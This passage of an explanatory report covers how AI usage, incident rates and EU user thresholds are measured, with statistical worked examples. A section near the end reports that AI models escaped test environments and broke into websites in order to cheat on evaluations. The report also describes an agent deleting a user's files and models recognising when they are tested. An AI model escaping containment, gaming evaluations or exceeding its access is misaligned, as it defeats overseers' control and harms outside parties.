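Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people on each list, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose that of 10,000 people, 3,000 appear in logs as using a chatbot, 3,500 say they use one, and 2,400 are on both lists. The logs contain 2,400 of the 3,500 people who reported use, or about 69%. If the logs contain the same share of all users, the total is 3,000 × 3,500 ÷ 2,400 = 4,375. The two lists together include 4,100 different people, so an estimated 275 users are on neither.

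The method assumes that people on one list are no more likely than other users to be on the second list. Heavy users break this assumption because they are likely to appear in logs and unlikely to forget that they use a chatbot. The population in the next table would produce exactly the same lists.

| | Actual users | In the logs | Say they use a chatbot | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 2,000 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
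| Light users | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 600 |
| All users | 5,000 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 2,400 |

The true total is 5,000, so the estimate is 625 too low. Heavy users are 40% of all users but 57% of those who report use, and the logs cover them best. The overlap therefore puts the logs' coverage at 69% of users instead of the actual 60%, and dividing by this inflated figure makes the estimated total too low. People who deny their use in surveys and also keep out of the logs lower the estimate in the same way.

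Applying the formula separately to heavy and light users gives 2,000 and 3,000, which is correct. Researchers could sort people by asking how often they use a chatbot, though differences within each group would still cause some error. Those differences lower the estimate, while failed matches raise it. If researchers overlook 10% of the true matches, perhaps because some people have second accounts, m falls to 2,160 and the estimate rises to 4,861. This is close to the true total of 5,000 only because the two errors nearly cancel. Matching also requires names or other identifiers, and people who agree to it may not be typical users.

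### How Microsoft scales its records to whole countries

Microsoft can observe AI use in many countries that have no good survey of it. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how the company estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI:

share using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

The first term comes mainly from Windows computers with at least 90 minutes of use in a month and covers 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. People can opt out of sending these data. If a country's opt-in rate is below average, Microsoft blends the country's observed rate with the world average. For example, if the opt-in rate is half the average, the country's own data get half the weight, so an observed rate of 60% and a world average of 30% give an estimate of 45%.

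This adjustment may help explain a large gap between two estimates for Denmark. Microsoft estimated 27% for mid-2025, while Eurostat's survey that year found 48%. The two figures for Romania are much closer, at 15% and 18%. Misra and colleagues suggest that public attitudes, education or regulation might explain why Denmark is behind similarly rich countries. But if many Danes opt out, the adjustment alone could have lowered a high rate.

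Microsoft estimates how many people have a computer by dividing the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share. With 60 million devices and a share of 75%, a country would have 80 million computers and tablets. If the true share were 60%, it would have 100 million. Microsoft then converts devices per person to a scale from 0.1 in the country with the fewest to 1 at the level of the top tenth of countries. The result is a rough index of access, not a count of computer owners. The method also assumes that Windows users are typical of all computer users in their AI use. If 30% of Windows users used AI but 60% of Mac users did, and a fifth of computers were Macs, the true rate among computer users would be 36%.

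To estimate phone use, Microsoft assumes that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as web traffic, and that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. For example, if 20% of people used AI on a computer and 24% on a phone, Microsoft's method would put the overlap at 4.8% (20% × 24%) and the total at 39%. But if 60% of the computer users also used AI on a phone, the overlap would be 12% and the total 32%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger than they assume, but expect this to cause only a slight overestimate.

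Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that countries with too little data get the average for their region, so several in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. Adjusting these values for internet access can give implausible results. Burundi gets East Africa's average of 6.4%, but only about 12% of its people are online. This would mean that 55% of its internet users use AI, a higher rate than Norway's. Misra and colleagues leave such countries out of their main comparison of internet users but include the figures in their appendix. Microsoft's data are also limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, yet the researchers estimate that China has more than 195 million AI users, the most of any country.

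Microsoft estimated that 18.8% of working-age people worldwide and 33.0% in the United States used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The American figure looks low compared with the Real-Time Population Survey, in which 45% of employed adults used generative AI for work in May 2026. If about 70% of working-age people have jobs, people who use AI at work would make up nearly 32% of the working-age population. Microsoft's figure would then leave only about 1.5 percentage points for students, the unemployed and people who use AI only at home. However, the survey recruits its respondents online, so its figure may be too high.

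As with other usage figures, Microsoft's trends are more reliable than its levels. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that AI use in South Korea has grown 43% since the first half of 2025, and a constant error in Windows' market share would not affect that figure. But the estimates are a poor basis for testing whether AI makes countries richer. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI use and GDP per person. Rich countries have more computers, and the formula for estimating AI use multiplies by access to computers, so the two would correlate somewhat even if computer owners everywhere used AI equally.

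### The Brookings proposal for an intensity index

Brookings proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index for the United States, an idea it credits to the policy group SeedAI. AI providers already count the tokens or requests they process. They would convert these counts into a common unit, the "normalized token equivalent", and report totals by industry and region without identifying customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, could set the standards for measuring and reporting tokens. Surveys such as the Census Bureau's and Gallup's would show how many firms and workers use AI, while the provider data would show how intensively they use it. (The article's corresponding author is affiliated with Gallup.)

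Even an imperfect common unit would be useful, because providers' own figures are hard to compare. But NIST would first have to decide what the unit should hold constant. The two models described earlier summarised the same document, one using 1,300 tokens and the other 5,690. Correcting for how each model splits text would reduce the second figure to about 4,380, still more than three times the first. Correcting for the work done would make the two figures equal. Converting by price would make the index depend on discounts. NIST would also need new conversion factors whenever companies released new models, and each revision could look like a change in use.

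Dividing the total by industry would also cause errors. Brookings wants to use the industry codes of the firms or clients that use AI, but a provider may know only its direct customer. If a hospital uses an assistant built by a software company, the hospital's tokens would probably count towards software instead of health care.

The index would depend on providers' cooperation. Suppose three providers process 50, 30 and 20 units, and the third starts reporting a year after the others. The reported total would jump by 25% with no change in use. Statisticians could avoid this by comparing only providers that reported in both years, but they would then miss customers who moved to one that did not report. They would also miss open-weight models that firms run on their own machines. Banks and hospitals have good reason to keep confidential data in-house, so the index could fall in those industries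 while their use of AI grew.

A surge of AI use in legal services might give early warning of changes in the demand for lawyers, as Brookings suggests, but the same surge would appear if lawyers were using AI to take on more clients.

### Which claims about AI's effects the data can support

The evidence is strongest on who uses AI. In both surveys and browsing panels, use is growing and is higher among younger people. Blank and colleagues found that gaps in AI use on American home computers were widening, both by age and by income. Logs and surveys give partly similar results on which occupations use AI most. Yin and Ogut found correlations of 0.25 to 0.39 between an occupation's representation on a platform and workers' own reports of using AI. Correlations that low support a broad contrast between office and manual work, but not a ranking of hundreds of occupations.

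Claims about job losses are much harder to support. A worker who loses a job to AI stops using chatbots for work, so usage logs are better for identifying people AI helps than people it replaces. According to TechInformed, Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but tentative signs of slower hiring among workers aged 22 to 25. The unemployment finding is evidence against mass unemployment in the jobs their score identifies, but it does not rule out a smaller effect, or losses in jobs whose work rarely appears on Claude. Any slowdown in hiring is hard to attribute to AI, because the score gives so much weight to computing jobs, where hiring may have slowed for other reasons.

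Studies of health could go wrong in a similar way. Yin and Ogut found that occupations prominent in Claude's logs tended to have higher pay and lower rates of smoking, short sleep and severe distress. Each association is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers tested 15 outcomes. The health data came from 2017 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot have caused the differences. A researcher who compared the same scores with this year's health data might well find the same pattern and attribute it to AI.

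Following the same people over time, including those who do not use AI, gives better evidence of AI's effects. Blank and colleagues did this for browsing at home, and used the sites people visited just before and after ChatGPT to infer what they used it for. They could not see what people did offline. A comparable study of jobs would follow a representative group of workers and record their tasks, AI use, employment and pay. It would also need some workers to use AI more than others for reasons unrelated to their prospects, for example because their employer gave AI tools to randomly chosen offices a year before the rest.

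## Turning incident reports into incident rates

AI incident rates use counts from news reports and, increasingly, from reports that companies must file by law. Both sources record only some incidents.

### Who records AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, an open collection launched in 2020, accepts cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, usually as a news report, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that the database favours English-language media and prominent cases. The total of 362 incidents for 2025 is also provisional, because editors keep updating the data for past years. TechRound, using the same database, gives 346 for 2025.

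The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort the events into incidents (AI led to actual harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. Stanford HAI reports an average of 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, a pace of about 3,900 a year and more than ten times the database's total.

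The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 entries, including hazards, on 10 November 2026 and about 19,660 on 5 December, a pace of more than 10,000 new entries a year. Many of these entries are only warnings. Of the eight dated 5 December, five were hazards, including a speech by the head of MI6 about the dangers of AI. A fall in the price of Bitcoin the day before appears twice.

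Some incidents must be reported by law. California's SB 53 gives developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful kind, 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. If people are in imminent danger, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. National Law Review gives two examples of critical safety incidents: a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. New York and Illinois have also passed incident reporting laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

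The EU's AI Act defines "serious incidents" more broadly, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Even so, Booth (2026) notes in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that only the most serious or safety-critical incidents meet the reporting threshold in the EU or California.

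California has no yearly total yet. Its first summary, due on 1 January 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated. The underlying reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

### What one entry stands for

Twice as many entries in an incident database do not mean twice as much harm, because a single entry can represent almost any amount of harm. The AI Incident Database has one entry for scammers who sent a Florida couple an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy, one for a scam network with 15,500 web domains, and one for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. The OECD's monitor has one entry for AI-assisted fraud across Brazil, which costs up to 57.8 billion reais a year, and one for a South Korean student who cheated in exams.

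The count also depends on what editors look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026, including a fraud dated to January 2020. Twenty-five of the entries are about political manipulation, and 14 of those concern Kosovo, because Atherton, an editor of the database, chose to search the local press there for earlier cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

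### From reports to a rate

The number of reports, as explained at the start, is the true rate times exposure times the reporting share. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = reports ÷ (exposure × reporting share)

Suppose incident reports triple while use quadruples. If the share of incidents that get reported stays the same, the true rate of incidents per use changes by a factor of 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, a fall of 25%. If that share also doubles, perhaps because more journalists cover AI, the factor is 3 ÷ (4 × 2) = 0.375, a fall of 62.5%. If the share instead halves because editors lose interest in such stories, the factor is 3 ÷ (4 × 0.5) = 1.5, a rise of 50%.

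Nobody has measured the reporting share for AI incidents. Atherton told Booth that growing media scrutiny explains part of the rise in incidents in the database. An analysis on the AI Incident Database's website also found that by 2019 journalists had shifted their attention from robot accidents to broader issues such as predictive policing. The reporting share therefore differs between kinds of harm and changes at different times for each.

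The database probably records a very low share of incidents overall. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 8% of organisations said they had had an AI incident in 2025. If only 1% of the roughly 6 million American companies with employees had one, there would have been at least 60,000 incidents in the United States alone, most of them presumably minor. The database's worldwide total of 362 is 0.6% of that. The database's count also rose by 55% from 2024, while the share of surveyed organisations reporting an incident stayed at 8%, although those organisations reported more incidents each.

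Researchers could try to estimate the number of missing incidents by checking how many incidents appear in both the database and the OECD's monitor. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. Because both collections depend on journalists, the result would at best be an estimate of how many incidents reached the news.

The OECD instead divides incidents by all AI news events and finds that the proportion has fallen. This correction helps if newspapers cover everything about AI more than they used to. But more stories about AI companies' share prices would also lower the proportion, even if AI were harming people as often as before.

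### How the uncertainty adds up

Uncertainty in each of the three quantities carries over into the rate. Suppose a figure could be too high or too low by a factor of F, so that F = 2 means the truth is somewhere between half and double the estimate. If the errors are independent, the factors combine through their logarithms:

(ln F)² = (ln F for reports)² + (ln F for exposure)² + (ln F for reporting share)²

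For the reports, F reflects only chance. If incidents happen independently, F = e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)) for the 95% range of the growth from a incidents to b. The next table assumes that growth in exposure and growth in the reporting share are each uncertain by a factor of two.

| Uncertainty factor for the change in | 233 incidents, then 362 | 3 incidents, then 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1.2 | 4.0 |
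| Exposure | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Reporting share | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| True rate | 2.7 | 5.5 |

When there are hundreds of incidents, nearly all the uncertainty in the rate comes from exposure and the reporting share, so a perfect count would barely help. But the count is the most uncertain of the three when there are only a handful of incidents. Even if exposure and the reporting share are known exactly, a rise from three incidents to six is compatible with anything from a halving of the true rate to an eightfold increase.

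The first column uses the database's real totals for 2024 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, the OECD's estimate of chatbot use rose 56%, from 18% to 28% of the population, so incidents per user hardly changed. But with an error factor of 2.7, the true rate could have fallen by nearly two thirds or almost tripled. The range would be wider if the errors were not independent. For example, a famous new chatbot might attract both reporters and users that the estimate misses, and both errors would make AI look more dangerous than it is.

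### Choosing the exposure

The right measure of exposure depends on how the harm occurs. For harm from companionship, it is the number of people who use a chatbot as a companion or the hours they spend doing so. Measuring exposure by total use can lead to the opposite conclusion, as this invented service shows.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1 billion | 5 billion | +400% |
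| Hours of companionship | 20 million | 30 million | +50% |
| Cases of serious harm | 40 | 90 | +125% |
| Cases per billion conversations | 40 | 18 | −55% |
| Cases per million hours of companionship | 2 | 3 | +50% |

Most of the new conversations were about programming, which obscured the growing danger to people who used the chatbot for companionship. A company that published only the fourth row would mislead readers even though the figure was correct. Calculating the fifth row accurately requires estimating how much use is companionship, and that estimate is subject to classifier errors.

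Users are a better denominator than hours when the danger is becoming dependent, which happens to a person once. If the danger comes mostly from very long sessions, neither total is enough, because 30 million hours spread over many people are safer than the same hours concentrated in a few.

Incident rates for AI agents can be calculated per task or per action. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of doing damage. A task of 10 actions then goes wrong about 1% of the time, and a task of 500 actions about 39% of the time. As people give agents longer jobs, damage per task can rise almost fortyfold while damage per action stays the same. Someone deciding whether to hand over a job needs the rate per task, and an engineer checking whether a new model is more careful needs the rate per action. Both rates should leave out agents that could not have caused the harm in question. In November 2026,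 the OECD's monitor recorded that Claude had deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which were later recovered. A per-task rate for that kind of incident should count only tasks in which an agent had permission to delete files.

Calculating a fraud rate may not require a figure for AI use. A criminal can make one fake video of a politician and show it to a million people, so the number of victims depends little on how much anyone uses AI. It is more useful to divide the number of AI-assisted frauds by the adult population, which gives a rate per 100,000 adults, or by the total number of frauds, which gives the share in which criminals used AI.

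It would also be hard to link many frauds to any one company's usage. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. In a statement of research priorities from a Singapore conference, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that open-weight models play a part in many cases of misuse. No company can fully count the use of these models.

### Crashes per mile

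Regulators of automated vehicles have faced the same problem. Since 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes, but Lin and colleagues point out that these reports don't include the miles driven, so they don't provide a crash rate. One crash can also produce several reports.

The reporting share varies too, because companies differ in how much they learn about crashes. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, and 273 of them involved Teslas. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often hear of a crash only if the owner complains. One cannot tell from the count alone whether Tesla's system was more dangerous, more widely used or better monitored.

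Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, could calculate its crash rate because it knew its own mileage. Kusano and colleagues at the company compared the rate over 7.14 million driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers. They found about 0.4 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 2.8 for human drivers.

That rate corresponds to only three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 20. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 1.2 per million miles. Even the top of that range is less than half the human rate, so a small count can be enough to show a difference when the difference is large. The comparison still depends on a human benchmark that matches the cars' roads and driving conditions, and it was made by the company whose cars were being evaluated.

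Seven million miles is far too few to compare death rates. If nothing has gone wrong in n tries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one event 95% of the time. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower.

### Side effects per prescription

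Drug regulators work with reports that doctors and patients mostly send in voluntarily. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of such systems and found that a typical system missed 94% of side effects, a reporting share of about 6%.

Regulators can still identify a dangerous drug from reports if they divide the number of reports by the number of prescriptions. Staffa, Chang and Green did this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2002 for statins, which lower cholesterol but can rarely destroy muscle tissue. The table shows reported US deaths from this side effect, omitting fluvastatin, which had none.

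| Statin | Reported deaths | Prescriptions | Deaths per million prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerivastatin | 31 | 9.8 million | 3.16 |
| Lovastatin | 19 | 99.2 million | 0.19 |
| Simvastatin | 14 | 116.1 million | 0.12 |
| Atorvastatin | 6 | 140.4 million | 0.04 |
| Pravastatin | 3 | 81.4 million | 0.04 |

Cerivastatin had somewhat more reported deaths than lovastatin, but its rate of reported deaths was more than 16 times as high. Differences in reporting could explain that whole gap only if doctors were 16 times as likely to report a death from cerivastatin as one from lovastatin. If doctors usually report 6% of such deaths, they would have had to report nearly all of those from cerivastatin. Its manufacturer, Bayer, had already withdrawn the drug in August 2001.

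For chatbots, we have only incident counts, as in the table's first column. At least eight of the 11 entries on chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks in Atherton's summer batch concern ChatGPT, and one concerns Character.AI. If Character.AI had a fiftieth of ChatGPT's users, its rate would be about six times as high. But that rate would depend on a single case, so it wouldn't support a conclusion either.

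### Which remedies carry over

The most useful remedy is to collect data on how much a model is used along with incident reports. On California's form for critical safety incidents, developers give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally, but not how much people had used the model. Adding the number of tasks or hours of the relevant kind of use would take developers little work. The state would then have to publish the figures by type of incident, because a single total cannot be matched to any particular kind of use.

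A second lesson, from Tesla, is that companies that monitor more closely will report more incidents. Regulators could reduce this effect by requiring all companies to run the same checks on their logs, such as a search for agents that deleted files without permission. Otherwise a company's reports may fall only because it has stopped looking for incidents.

Medicine's independent count of use, the denominator in an incident rate, is harder to copy. Pharmacies record prescriptions, so a drug company cannot make its product look safer by inflating its sales. With AI, the company that reports the incidents usually also counts the use. Cloud companies that host other firms' models could independently count some business use, but not use of ChatGPT or of models on private machines.

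When drug regulators don't know how much a drug is used, they compare the mix of reports about it with the mix for other drugs. If 20 of 100 reports about one drug concern the liver, compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about all others, the ratio is 20% ÷ 5% = 4, which is a reason to investigate. Usage cancels out because it affects all reports about the drug equally. Researchers could do the same for chatbots by comparing the share of each one's incidents that involve self-harm. The method fails if journalists associate one chatbot with a particular harm and look for more examples. It can also make a chatbot look dangerous just because the chatbot causes few other problems.

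### When a single case matters more than a rate

One can object that rates are irrelevant for catastrophic or new kinds of harm. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. Dividing that one case by ChatGPT's billion users would give a meaningless rate, since no member of the public was using the models. The case mattered because it showed that such an escape could happen.

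The objection is right about harms that nobody has seen before, and about harms so large that even one would be too many. Waiting for a rate would be reckless in these cases. By the rule of 3 ÷ n, a million tasks without a catastrophe still allow a true rate as high as three per million, which would mean 3,000 catastrophes at a billion tasks a year. A single case can also prompt action without statistics. According to an earlier copy of the OECD's monitor, Australia announced an AI safety regulator, with rapid incident reporting, after an OpenAI agent breached a government health website.

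A cluster of incident reports is weak evidence that incidents are becoming more frequent. After OpenAI's disclosure, the public learned of similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, Mission Local reports, and Reuters tied OpenAI to an earlier case in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. Agents may have been escaping more often, or companies and journalists may have started looking for escapes. The May case suggests that at least some of the apparent surge came from better reporting. Nobody can tell how much without the number of test runs and a consistent way of detecting escapes.

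Rates are also needed to check whether a fix has worked. Suppose a developer recorded four escape attempts in 2,000 test runs before a fix and six in 30,000 afterwards. The count rose by half, but the rate fell by 90%. That would be good evidence that the fix worked, unless the model had learned to recognise when it was being tested, which Bengio and colleagues list among the problems evaluations must now overcome. Near misses are more useful than disasters for checking fixes because there are more of them, but reporting laws with high thresholds leave them out. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that even the Hugging Face break-in shows the need for stronger rules on sharing information.

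## Laws that apply above a number of users

Some laws impose duties on an AI service once it has a certain number of users, even if no one has recorded an incident. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines, and it places its heaviest duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT to this group.

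### Why lawmakers count users

The total harm a service causes is the number of its users multiplied by the average harm to each. Nobody knows the average harm for a new service, but a regulator can ask how many users it has. According to the European Commission's report *on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), services that reach a tenth of the population pose risks of a different scope from those of smaller services, and their failures can affect people in many countries and be hard to identify and correct. A high threshold also spares small firms the cost of risk assessments.

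A threshold based only on the number of users ignores the share of users who are harmed. Suppose a general chatbot with 50 million users seriously harms one in a million of them each year, and a companionship app with 500,000 users seriously harms one in 5,000. The app harms 100 people a year and the chatbot harms 50, but only the chatbot has enough users to exceed the threshold.

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, argued in court that user numbers are a poor way to identify dangerous platforms. The EU's General Court disagreed, because a large marketplace can bring dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the population. But the court asked only whether the criterion was "manifestly inappropriate", according to the law firm A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), so a rough measure can pass.

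The European Commission concluded in its report that the threshold works well, citing the variety of services above it and how quickly it had caught two new marketplaces, Temu and Shein. This is good evidence that the threshold catches large services quickly, but showing that the most harmful services are large would require a comparison with those below the threshold.

### Who counts as a user under the Act

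The DSA counts "active recipients". On a platform, these are people who post something or see what others have posted. On a search engine, they are people who submit a query and see results. They count even if they have no account and buy nothing.

The Act's preamble asks companies to count someone who uses both a website and an app only once, where possible. It does not require them to track individuals, and it allows but does not require them to exclude bots. Two companies with identical audiences can therefore report different numbers. The company that tracks people more closely will find more duplicates and report fewer users, so a company that protects its users' privacy may be more likely to cross the threshold.

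Every six months, companies must publish their average monthly users over the previous six months. This average understates the current audience of a fast-growing service. If a service grows steadily from 30 million users in the first month to 60 million in the sixth, its average is 45 million, which only equals the threshold, although its current audience is already a third above it. Once the Commission designates a service as "very large", it has another four months to comply.

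Some companies publish figures too vague for the public to tell how close their services are to the threshold. The photo site Pexels stated only that its average number of users for January to June 2026 was "below 45 million". The Commission and national regulators can ask for the actual number and how the company calculated it.

The Commission can also designate a service using "any other information available" to it. The European Commission's list of designated services shows that it made its own decision on whether the pornography sites Pornhub and Stripchat were above or below 45 million users. It found that Stripchat was below and ended that site's designation in May 2025. A service can be designated after one average of 45 million users, but it loses the designation only after an uninterrupted year below that number, according to the text of the Act in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms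 & Engines*.

The numbers on the list are not directly comparable. Most are the companies' own counts, and according to a note, the Commission has not endorsed their methods. The numbers also seem to come from different years. The November 2026 list gives Temu 75 million users, but the Commission's 2025 report gave about 93.7 million for October 2024. Either Temu lost a fifth of its users or the list shows an older count.

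### The missing counting method

The Act allows the Commission to set a common counting method through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. A&L Goodbody noted that the Commission had not done so by September 2025. The lack of a common method led to a second court case, about the yearly fee that designated services pay for their supervision.

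Each service's fee depends on its number of users, so the Commission needed comparable figures. Companies had used different methods, and some had claimed confidentiality. The Commission therefore made its own estimates with data from the traffic firms Similarweb and Sensor Tower. TikTok sued, and in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court held that a common method was lawful but that the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act. The court annulled the fee decision but left it in force for up to 12 months after the judgment became final, so that the Commission could replace it.

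The General Court also observed that the fee depends on each service's users relative to the others, not on the absolute number. Outside estimates are therefore much better suited to dividing the fee than to deciding whether a service meets a threshold. If Similarweb underestimated every service's users by 38.7%, the gap from Google Analytics in Jansen and colleagues' comparison, each service would still pay the correct share of the fee. But a service with 73 million users would appear to have just under 45 million and could escape designation.

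The same judgment requires "active recipient" to have one meaning throughout the Act, so a user-counting method the Commission adopts for fees could also affect which services cross the threshold. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (March 2026) reported new lawsuits by Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat, partly about the user figures.

### When a company cannot separate its users

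Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other companies. Only the part of the business that sells other companies' goods is an online platform under the Act, because a platform has to carry information from third parties. More than 83 million people a month used the site. Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them counted, based on the other sellers' share of the value of sales.

The General Court rejected that estimate in September 2025 (Court of Justice of the EU, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation*, 2025). The Act counts people who see third-party information, whether or not they buy anything. Someone who looks at other sellers' coats and then buys one of Zalando's own has seen that information but adds nothing to the other sellers' revenue.

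Zalando could not identify which users had seen products sold by other companies. An item sold by both Zalando and another company had a single page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. The court ruled that the Commission could therefore treat all 83 million users as exposed to those products, nearly three times Zalando's own estimate.

The court decided who bears the consequences when nobody knows how many people looked at other sellers' goods, without finding that 83 million actually had. As A&L Goodbody reads the judgment, a company must choose a reliable method that does not underestimate its users, and the lack of an official method is no excuse. This gives companies a reason to keep good records, since poor ones lead to a higher count. A figure produced this way is therefore an upper limit and a poor estimate of real use.

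In *Classification as VLOP*, Zalando told heise online that the lack of a common method for counting users makes the law's application inconsistent, and said it would appeal. It has since started to report two user numbers, 74.5 million for its own shop and 26.8 million for third-party content. The second is 40% below the threshold. Zalando was still on the Commission's list in November 2026 despite the new count.

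### ChatGPT's search users

OpenAI can count people who use ChatGPT to search the web separately from its other users, and it reports only that group. Its notices list a monthly average in the EU of 11.2 million for the six months to October 2024, 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. The designation was based on a figure of 159.1 million.

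*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes these 159.1 million as "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU. Most people mainly use ChatGPT to chat, which need not involve a search. If everyone had been counted, the service would probably have crossed the threshold earlier. Applying the OECD's average of 18% for January 2025 to the EU's 450 million people gives about 80 million monthly chatbot users, most of them presumably on ChatGPT. OpenAI was reporting about half that number at the time. The definition of a user therefore probably mattered more in early 2025 than the accuracy of the count.

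The number of search users also depends on how the product works. ChatGPT searches the web automatically for some questions, so a person can become a search user without asking for a search. If each message has a probability p of triggering one, the share of people who search at least once in n messages is:

share counted = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 100 million people each send 20 messages a month and 1% of messages trigger a search, 18 million people count as search users. If 5% of messages do, 64 million count. A change in the software could therefore move a service across the threshold even if its users asked the same questions.

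The company's count of 159.1 million may also include some people more than once. Eurostat's 2025 survey implies that roughly 110 million people aged 16 to 74 had recently used generative AI of any kind. Duplicates may account for some of the difference, though growth since the survey could explain much of it, and the company's count may include children.

Such duplicates hardly affect designation, because the count is 3.5 times the threshold. The Commission probably found it harder to decide what kind of service ChatGPT is. It designated Shein two months after Shein reported 108 million users, but designated ChatGPT about eleven months after the end of the period in which ChatGPT averaged 120.4 million. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

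Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that it covers information retrieval but not the chat, and that the platform label would have given OpenAI protection from liability. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission does not appear to have separated the two functions, and think the chat could fall within OpenAI's risk assessment as a "related system". The Commission had not published the decision by early November, so outsiders could not check its wording.

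The answer matters for the harms that conversation logs help to track. A person can confide in ChatGPT about suicide for months without triggering a web search. That person would not be counted in the 159.1 million, and if Stan's reading is right, the Act would not require OpenAI to assess the risk to them. The new duties, which also include independent audits and data access for researchers, start in January 2027.

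### How much error a legal count can carry

The Commission designated the games platform Roblox on the same day as ChatGPT. Roblox had reported 46.6 million users, 3.6% above the line. The share of reported users that could be duplicates or bots before a service drops to 45 million is:

tolerable error = 1 − 45 million ÷ reported users

| Service | Reported monthly users in the EU | Tolerable error |
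|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (search only) | 159.1 million | 72% |
| Reddit | 57.2 million | 21% |
| WhatsApp | 51.7 million | 13% |
| Roblox | 46.6 million | 3.4% |
| XNXX | 45 million | 0% |

Facebook estimated that about 16% of its accounts in 2019 were duplicate or false. If other services had counted accounts without correcting for this, an error of that size would change whether the law applies to WhatsApp, Roblox and the pornography site XNXX, but not to Reddit or ChatGPT. Roblox's account count could be higher or lower than its number of users, because some children have several accounts and others share one.

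If errors in Roblox's count follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, there is about a one in four chance that the true figure is below the 45 million threshold. A service that reports 43 million users could actually have more than 45 million even if it undercounted by less than 5%.

LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users, only 0.4% above the threshold, and separately 132.5 million logged-out visits. The Act also counts people who see content without logging in, so LinkedIn's legal total is higher than 45.2 million. Adding the two numbers would not give that total, because one person can make many visits and may also have an account.

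Some services will fall close to any fixed threshold, where a counting error of 3% can change their obligations. The change would be smaller if duties increased in steps, for example with a basic risk assessment at 10 million users and a full one at 45 million. However, more services would have to be counted carefully because there would be more thresholds.

### Thresholds in other laws

The EU's AI Act, California and China also use numbers of users, but they count different people and attach different consequences.

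| Law | Threshold | Who counts | Who checks | Penalty for a wrong count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million active recipients a month in the EU | The service, which must publish the figure | The Commission and national regulators | Fines of up to 1% of yearly worldwide turnover for incorrect information, and up to 6% for other breaches |
| EU AI Act | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | The developer, with no duty to publish | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to its requests |
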